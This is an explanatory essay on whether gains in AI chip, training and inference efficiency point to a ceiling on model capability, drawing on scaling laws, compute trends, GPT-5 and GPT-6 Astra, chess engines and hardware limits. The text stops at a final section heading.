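# Do efficiency gains in AI chips, training and inference show that model capability is nearing a limit?

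## What is efficiency in AI, and what would a capability ceiling be?

Efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much a system can do for the computation or money it takes to build and run it. It has risen quickly because each generation of chips delivers more arithmetic per dollar, researchers find training methods that need less arithmetic, and better serving software lowers the cost of each answer. A capability ceiling would be a level of ability that more computation could not raise. People who follow the field disagree about how the two are connected. Some take the steady gains in efficiency as evidence that no ceiling is in sight. Others expect the gains to run out, or see the industry's turn to efficiency as a sign that building bigger models has stopped working. They disagree partly because "efficiency" and "limit" each have several meanings.

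### Training, inference and loss

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have billions of them or more. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After each batch of text, an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Inference, also called serving, means running the finished model to produce output. The developer pays for a training run once, but inference adds an expense for every token.

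Engineers measure the computation used to train and run a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one for multiplication and one for addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 140 billion FLOP for each token it processes. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 170 times Chinchilla's total, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines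 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, about 1.4 if it gave the right token a one in four chance, and about 4.6 if it gave a one in a hundred chance. Averaging over a large sample of text gives the model's loss in nats per token (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

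### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one curve to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

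L is the loss. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can represent only part of the structure of language. B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants from the fit, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Ten times the parameters therefore cuts the first term by slightly more than half, and ten times the data cuts the second by slightly less than half. Halving either term again requires about another factor of ten, so the formula itself implies diminishing returns.

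Because training compute is about 6ND, a fixed budget has to be divided between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it needed less compute to run. This efficiency gain came from dividing the training compute better and required no new chip. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer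 a smaller model trained for longer.

### The floor under prediction error

E, the irreducible loss, is the loss that remains in the formula when N and D both go to infinity. Many continuations are reasonable after "she was born in", and even the best possible predictor could only give each one its true probability. The average surprise that remains is the entropy of the text, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats as a property of the data alone. The original fit put E at 1.69 nats per token, about the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

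So E is a floor on prediction error. Reading it as a ceiling on ability runs into several problems, and the first is that nobody has measured it. It is extrapolated to infinite size from models of finite size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula and got 1.82 for E. The original optimizer had stopped too early. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, the refit reduces the estimated distance to the floor by about a third, from 0.23 nats to 0.16. The floor is still uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats it as unknown and tries several assumed values. One of its fits gives a floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent text, compared with a loss of 0.334 for the best model measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, but the fitting procedure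 did not allow a floor above that model's loss.

The floor also depends on the kind of text. For the open model OLMo, *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports fitted limiting losses of 0.72 bits per character on web text and 1.20 on poetry. A phone number is easy to predict if it appeared earlier in the document and close to random otherwise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor into a part that extra context can lower and a part that it cannot, and more parameters and data change neither.

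The larger problem is that a system can have much lower loss than a person and still be much worse at nearly everything people want from it. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with language models on ordinary web text and found people consistently worse at predicting the next token than even small models such as GPT-2-large. Yet nobody would have chosen GPT-2-large over a person for most work that involves language.

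A flattening loss curve does not have to mean flattening usefulness. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size to generate images, then trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had levelled off near its floor. They suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits of information, which barely change the average loss. Because the result concerns small images, it shows only that the same could be true of language. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) similarly distinguish performance, a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, which are more difficult to quantify and may appear abruptly.

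The formula also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers train models further after that, and they can use test-time compute, which is extra inference work such as longer reasoning, to get a better answer from the same parameters. Ability may still have a ceiling, but E does not show where it is.

### Effective compute

Three things determine how much useful training a developer gets, and they multiply:

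effective compute = spending × price-performance × training efficiency

Spending is the money that goes into computation. Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar of chip spending buys. Spending multiplied by price-performance gives physical compute, measured in FLOP. Training efficiency is the compute a reference method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the new method needs one FLOP where the reference needs three, a run of 10²⁴ physical FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP.

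*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the last factor more exactly. If an old method needs compute C to reach some result and a new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. It is a function of C because the gain may change with the size of the run. A gain that grows with compute is called scale-dependent.

An efficiency figure means little unless the reference method stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, the standard design of modern language models, that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design that scales worse, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

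Suppose a developer has $100 million to spend on compute for one training run this year, and the same amount for one run in each of the next three years. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is close to a factor of 3 a year. Both rates are uncertain, but they are held constant in the arithmetic below.

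| Years from start | Price-performance | Training efficiency | Effective compute from the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 27 | 89 |

On a fixed budget, effective compute grows about 4.5× a year, or roughly 89× in three years, and most of that growth comes from better methods. This calculation assumes constant utilization, meaning that training runs achieve the same share of the chips' peak speed throughout. In practice, budgets have also grown. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training runs, those for the most capable models of their time, rises 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× yearly gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the 5× a year that Epoch AI reports for physical training compute.

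### Cheaper or better

A developer can use an 89-fold efficiency gain in two ways. It can rebuild a model that originally cost $100 million for about $1.1 million, or it can spend $100 million again and get what would have cost $8.9 billion with the original chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. A catch-up gain is a fall in the cost of reaching a capability that some model already has, and a frontier gain is an increase in what the best-funded developers can reach.

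Catch-up gains are easy to see because the target is fixed. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Frontier gains are harder to express because something nobody has built before has no earlier price to compare. The Chinchilla formula can express them as reductions in loss. If the 89-fold increase went equally into parameters and data, the loss of a model at Chinchilla's scale would fall from about 1.92 to about 1.81, halving its distance from the fitted floor. The formula doesn't predict how much new ability that reduction of 0.11 nats would bring.

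The two rates can also differ. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates catch-up gains of 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with Ho and colleagues' 3×. The comparison is loose, because MIRI's figure covers a later period and includes training after the text-prediction stage. But followers can move faster because they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its predecessor BERT for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so a rate measured on catch-up does not carry over to the frontier.

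### Three meanings of a limit

People who write that AI is approaching its limits may mean that efficiency will soon stop improving. This would be an efficiency limit. Chips might stop getting cheaper per FLOP, or researchers might run out of better methods. If chips alone stalled in the example above, the same budget would buy 3× more effective compute a year instead of 4.5×, and 27× instead of 89× after three years. If methods stalled too, effective compute would grow only as fast as spending. Models could still improve in either case, but the improvements would cost more.

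Under a returns limit, effective compute keeps growing but capability no longer grows with it. This is a capability ceiling in the strict sense. Single tasks do have such ceilings. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more compute can improve them very little. Models can also reach the top of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, while the ability it samples still has room to grow, so saturation on one test is weak evidence about ability in general. Pilz and colleagues point out that near a performance ceiling, the leaders gain little from better efficiency while smaller developers catch up. Catch-up gains could therefore continue for years under a returns limit.

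The remaining possibility is an input limit, a shortage of money, electricity, chips or training data. More effective compute would still improve capability if developers could get it and had enough text to train on. From outside, this can look like a capability ceiling. In the original Chinchilla fit, a developer with only 1.4 trillion training tokens could not get the loss below about 1.84, however large the model. More text would lower the loss further, towards the fit's floor of 1.69.

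These limits can occur separately, but one may cause another. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important past efficiency gains were scale-dependent. If large gains are scale-dependent in general, a shortage of power or chips would also slow measured progress in methods, because developers would no longer reach the scales at which better methods help most.

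## Do efficiency gains point toward a ceiling or away from one?

The same efficiency gains lead people to opposite conclusions because each side adds its own assumption about what the gains mean. Three arguments are common:

- The trend argument: chips, training methods and serving software have improved quickly for years. Trends that have lasted this long usually continue. So no ceiling is in sight.
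- The retreat argument: developers would keep making training runs bigger if that still paid. They have turned to efficiency instead, and they can make each saving only once. So progress is close to its limit.
- The multiplier argument: better efficiency only increases effective compute. How much capability the increase buys is a separate question. So efficiency gains alone are not evidence for a ceiling or against one.

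### The trend argument

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has made the trend argument several times. He told Fortune (2025) that "there's no bend in the scaling laws", meaning that bigger models with more data and more chips still improve as predicted. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), quotes him as having "line of sight to much better models". He went furthest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). Asked how models will come to learn continuously, he answered that progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts close up, an idea he credited to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. On this view, when one source of gains runs out, another takes over.

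Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training methods were improving by about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Amodei and Brockman both run companies that raise money on the expectation of further progress. Brockman's statements are also mostly about the gains from larger training runs. Anyone who infers from rising efficiency that there is no ceiling has to assume that the efficiency trend will not slow.

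A trend that is about to bend can look very much like one that is not. Suppose training efficiency rises steadily by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is about 3.2× a year, close to the published estimates. Now compare it with a curve that starts at the same rate but can never gain more than 5 orders of magnitude in total. A simple curve of this kind is

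G(t) = 5 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

where t is the number of years and G is the gain so far in orders of magnitude.

| Years | Steady trend | Saturating curve | Steady trends with halving times of 14 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 to 7.2 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 to 10.8 |

After three years, the steady trend has delivered a 32-fold gain and the saturating curve a 20-fold gain. The last column shows why nobody could tell them apart. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the halving time was 8 months, but their data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range allows gains from 6-fold to almost 150-fold, and both curves fall well inside it. The saturating curve would stay inside it for about 15 years, by which time it would have delivered more than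 three quarters of all the gains it ever could.

The range hasn't narrowed so far, partly because developers publish little about their training compute and partly because models outgrow the benchmarks needed for a long comparison. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave his best guess for efficiency gains as 10× a year once post-training (the training that follows text prediction) is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Over three years, gains at the top of that interval would exceed the saturating curve's entire 5 orders of magnitude. The absence of a visible bend is therefore weak evidence that no bend is coming. Even a bend would show only that methods had stopped improving, which is a limit on efficiency rather than capability.

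### The retreat argument and GPT-5

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in a November 2025 interview that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Soon afterwards, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that the large savings from chips were nearly used up, and his fellow computer scientist Dan Fu replied that developers still leave much of their chips' capacity unused. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* disputes the blunter slogan that "deep learning is hitting a wall", citing gains from post-training and from models that reason for longer before they reply.

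GPT-5 looked like the best evidence of a retreat from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5's final training run had probably taken less compute than GPT-4.5's. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and released GPT-5 that August. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

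Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models for less money by expanding post-training than by expanding pre-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to train models to reason at length. This made post-training so much more effective that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling the far larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is rough because the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark.

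OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, that would have required experiments, post-training data and time that the company lacked under competitive pressure. OpenAI did not cut back on compute overall. Its projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

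GPT-4.5 seems to have gained about as much from its size as expected. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Meta released these models within eight months of one another, so they probably used similar methods. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it scored at or above the level the trend implied. The comparison is only approximate because it applies one company's trend to another company's models, but it gives no sign that scaling had stopped working. Other ways to improve models had become more cost-effective. GPT-5 was also a large improvement over GPT-4 on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment at its release to the many models released in between, which made the last step look small.

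The premise that savings run out is better supported. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the pre-training budget, it would equal that budget after eight months. Tripling it from there would double the cost of the whole training run. Developers could therefore scale post-training at little added cost only for a limited time, which Epoch AI expected to be little more than a year. The correction that produced Chinchilla was also a one-time gain, because a developer who has found the best balance between parameters and data cannot repeat that gain.

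In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that developers would therefore go back to larger training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI did go back to larger runs. In the spring of 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz about a new pre-trained base model, code-named Spud, that drew on about two years of research. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI called it the product of its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a site in Texas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The company already has plans for 400,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

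The larger run produced a better model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. These results contradict the claim that developers had given up on scale because it was no longer worthwhile. How much of the improvement came from scale is unclear, because OpenAI changed its methods at the same time and has not published the model's training compute. The number of GPUs is not enough to calculate that compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently the run used them.

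Developers may also turn to efficiency because they can't get more compute, regardless of the returns to scale. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted that growth in training compute would slow because of cost, a limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. It expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for part of the slowdown. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that, unless GPT-5 could do research itself, most gains after it would come from software. Both forecasts describe a limit on inputs, but spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and almost $40 billion on an annualized basis by the third quarter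 of 2026, although that includes the cost of serving customers.

### The multiplier argument

In an article for Epoch AI, Ho graphs the idea behind the multiplier argument, although he doesn't use it to argue about ceilings. He draws capability as a line that rises with training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the capability gained from the same compute depends on how steep the line is. Ho allows that the line may flatten at large scales.

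Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model's score on a coding test rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. On a reading test, it already scores 95%, and every tenfold increase halves its remaining errors. An 89-fold gain in effective compute, the three-year total from the earlier budget example, would add almost 20 points on the coding test and fewer than 4 on the reading test. Predicting either result from the efficiency figure would also require knowing how much capability improves with effective compute at the frontier, and many tasks show diminishing returns.

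The argument is weaker when a new method changes how performance scales with compute. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, for example, grew with scale, so each additional FLOP improved performance more than it did with LSTMs. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If better data or reasoning training lets a model do something that the older method could not have achieved at any scale, it has raised the ceiling, which is more than a saving in compute. Published efficiency estimates combine such improvements with pure savings in compute. Even pure savings have some bearing on limits, because they let a developer make models more capable before money, chips or electricity run short.

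### The end of Dennard scaling

Computing has a much longer record than language models, and one of its most reliable efficiency trends has already ended. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By itself this concerns only how many switches fit on a chip. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could also run faster without overheating. A transistor uses power roughly in proportion to

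C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, C and V each fall by 1.4 and f can rise by 1.4. Power per transistor then falls by 1.4², or about 2. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does about 2.8 times as much work for the same power.

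Dennard scaling stopped in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage grows steeply as the switching voltage falls. With the voltage stuck, a higher clock speed produced more heat than a chip could get rid of. Desktop processors had reached about 3.8 billion cycles a second by 2004. A forecaster who expected clock speeds to keep rising 40% every two years would have predicted more than 150 billion by 2026, but the fastest desktop chips run at about 6 billion.

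Transistor counts kept growing, though, and designers used the extra ones to put more processors side by side, most of all in GPUs. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of processors can share that work, so AI benefited enormously, much more than programs whose steps have to wait for one another. Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* suggests a way to test whether better hardware is what makes better algorithms possible. If it is, algorithms for parallel machines should have kept improving at their old pace after the shift to parallel hardware, while serial algorithms improved more slowly.

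Dennard scaling fits Brockman's picture of an exponential made of successive shifts, since a replacement arrived and the total supply of computation kept growing. It also shows that a trend can last thirty years and then stop within a few, for a physical reason that could not be seen in its past rate. A replacement was not guaranteed, and the one that came suited some tasks far better than others, fortunately for AI including neural networks. This history doesn't show how much capability computation produces, because it concerns only how well processors do arithmetic.

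### Hardware and software in chess

Chess engines provide more relevant evidence on that question because players' ratings measure ability directly. The Elo system uses the difference between two ratings to predict results. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Old engines also still run on new computers, so experimenters can separate the effects of hardware and software.

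*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) separated hardware gains from software gains in Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, by comparing version 3 from 2013 with version 13 from 2021. A good desktop chip costing under $1,000 could examine about eight times as many positions per second in 2021 as in 2013. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 rating points. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on a rating list that includes many engines and 631 points when Stockfish played only against itself. Hardware therefore explained 30% to 50% of the improvement, and software explained the rest. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one. Over eight years, that is a software gain of about 1.5× a year, compared with about 1.3× for hardware.

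The split is approximate. The old version needed five doublings of compute to catch up, but three doublings, or eight times the compute, closed only 30% to 50% of the gap, so the two measurements do not quite agree. The experiment also covered only fast games, of 30 seconds or less. An earlier attempt with Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, produced no rating because Stockfish won all 1,000 games, and losing every game does not show how large the gap is.

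Over a longer period, better software has greatly reduced the compute needed to play chess at world-champion level. IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a later engine, and found that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop processor from 1994, with two to three orders of magnitude less compute than Deep Blue used. The author doubts that future software will extend the reduction much beyond three orders of magnitude, because any program can do only so much with the few calculations such a slow machine allows.

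Chess also illustrates the multiplier argument. In tests of another engine, Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 rating points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. Each step doubled the compute. A software improvement that halved the compute needed for a search would have had the same effect, so the value of an efficiency gain depended heavily on how strong the engine already was.

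This flattening does not by itself show that a ceiling is near. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped create the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other at different search depths. He found that deeper search helped less once the rating passed about 2000. By 2021 Stockfish's rating was above 3500, far beyond any human player's. Chess does have a ceiling, perfect play, but no one could have told from the early slowdown how far away it was. Language models may behave differently, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most of the work people want from a language model has neither.

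### Algorithms that stopped improving

Chess is a single problem that many programmers have worked on, and progress is less uniform across a broader sample of problems. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) gathered 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains different methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. For a list of n = 1 million items, a method that takes about n² steps needs a trillion, while one that takes about n × log₂ n needs around 20 million.

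Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a way around an exponential explosion in the number of steps. How the rest compared with hardware depended on the size of the problem:

| Size of input | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
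|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Large gains from better methods are normal for some problems and absent for others, and they tend to be larger on larger inputs. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement was 15-fold for 100 items and about 4-million-fold for 100 million. Gains in language models also depend on scale. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could trace less than 100× of an estimated 22,000× gain in training efficiency to known innovations, and much of the rest appeared only in larger runs.

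Algorithms also improved less steadily than hardware, which got better a little at a time. A typical algorithm family in the survey went through long periods without change and had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm. A few years with little improvement in AI methods would therefore be weak evidence that the gains had ended, and rapid improvement over a few years would not guarantee more.

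Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithm families stall because they attract little research, some because their problems remain intractable even with better methods, and others because they have reached a mathematical limit. For instance, sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least about n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, already comes close to that. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a language model, so we can't tell from mathematics alone whether current methods are near their best.

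The survey covers only algorithms that find exact answers, which limits what it can show about capability. A faster sorting algorithm returns the same sorted list as a slow one, so every improvement in the survey is a catch-up gain. A language model has no fixed correct output, so a developer can use the saved compute to build a better model. The survey's stalled algorithm families are a reason to take an efficiency limit seriously, but they aren't evidence of a capability limit, because greater efficiency would not have changed their output.

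## Are AI chips still improving?

Peak AI chip performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (the 1.49 in the earlier budget example). By that measure, chips are still improving quickly. But a chip reaches peak performance only when its arithmetic never has to wait, which isn't the case for most real work. In December 2025, Dettmers and Fu argued over whether AI hardware was near its limit. Dettmers wrote mainly about how fast chips can get, and Fu about how little of their speed developers use.

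### What slows a chip down

The slowest of three components limits how fast a chip can run a large model. Arithmetic units multiply and add numbers. Memory supplies those numbers, at a rate called bandwidth. Links to other chips carry intermediate results, because the largest models don't fit on one chip.

An AI chip reads its own memory much faster than it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100, which accounted for most AI chip spending in 2023 and 2024, can do about 989 trillion FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. It reads its memory at 3,350 gigabytes (GB) a second, sends data to the other seven chips in its server at about 450 GB a second, and typically sends data to chips in other servers at about 50 GB a second.

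Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether a job will wait for memory:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP the job performs for each byte it reads. For an H100, P ÷ B is 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte, and a job with a lower intensity can't keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy.

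Generating text for one user has an intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte. To produce a token from a model with 30 billion 16-bit (2-byte) parameters, the chip reads all 60 GB of parameters, which takes 17.9 milliseconds, and performs 60 billion FLOP, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. Serving software therefore batches many requests together, so that the chip can use each parameter it reads for every request in the batch.

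| Requests in the batch | Time to read parameters | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 ms | 0.06 ms | 56 | 56 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 17.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 56 | 1,800 | 11% |
| 295 | 17.9 ms | 17.9 ms | 56 | 16,500 | 100% |
| 590 | 17.9 ms | 35.8 ms | 28 | 16,500 | 100% |

Up to 295 requests, adding users barely slows the answers. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and everyone's answers slow down. The last column shows the chip's utilization.

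Real servers seldom come close to 100%, partly because each conversation needs memory, which the table leaves out. A server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid reprocessing earlier text. If that takes 0.2 megabytes per token, a conversation of 50,000 tokens needs 10 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and the parameters fill 60, so it has room for two such conversations, far fewer than 295. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has 288 GB, 3.6 times as much, and would have room for 22 conversations, 11 times as many.

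Training makes better use of the arithmetic units, because the chip works on thousands of tokens at once and reuses each parameter many times. Delays in training come more from the links between chips, since thousands of chips have to combine their results after every batch of text.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers begins his argument with the resources needed to move data. A computer has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for combining, but he argues that those needed for movement grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small store of data on the processor. Processors have several levels of cache built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their data sits farther from the arithmetic units. Memory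 now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He writes that a designer could easily fit 10 exaFLOP a second (10¹⁹ operations) on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep up.

Dettmers then argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because most new ideas refine older ones and each adds less. He applies this to GPUs, saying that their performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added features that can each help only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data without tying up the processor, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic.

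Lower precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data a chip has to move for each number and roughly doubles how many numbers it can process. Going from 8 to 4 does the same. After that, only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit. Dettmers, who researches low-precision formats, thinks even those will involve a trade-off, because any further change will either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory.

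He still sees some gains in the design of whole racks, the cabinets that hold dozens of connected chips, and above all in moving KV caches between them efficiently. He expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He bases his conclusion about AI on the scaling laws, under which steady improvement requires exponentially more compute. As long as GPUs improved exponentially, developers could get that compute by increasing their spending roughly linearly. Now the spending itself has to grow exponentially, and he expected further scaling to become physically infeasible in one or perhaps two years.

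Nvidia's specifications support his starting point. The P100 of 2016 needed about 29 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy on 16-bit numbers, and the H100 of 2022 needed 295, because arithmetic had sped up ten times as much as memory. The GB300 has about 11 times the P100's memory bandwidth but, according to Epoch AI, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so bandwidth per dollar has only doubled in nine years. Over the last few years, though, arithmetic and memory have sped up at about the same rate, and the GB300 needs about 310 FLOP per byte, hardly more than the H100.

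The claim about 2018 is much weaker. The essay offers no price data for it, and several of the listed features are older than the supposed peak, including tensor cores, which arrived in 2017. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) covers much the same history with a different emphasis. In its account, every Nvidia generation since 2017 has added hardware to fix the bottleneck that the previous generation exposed. Each fix helps once, but a series of fixes can sustain a trend for as long as engineers find new bottlenecks they can fix.

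### Fu's reply

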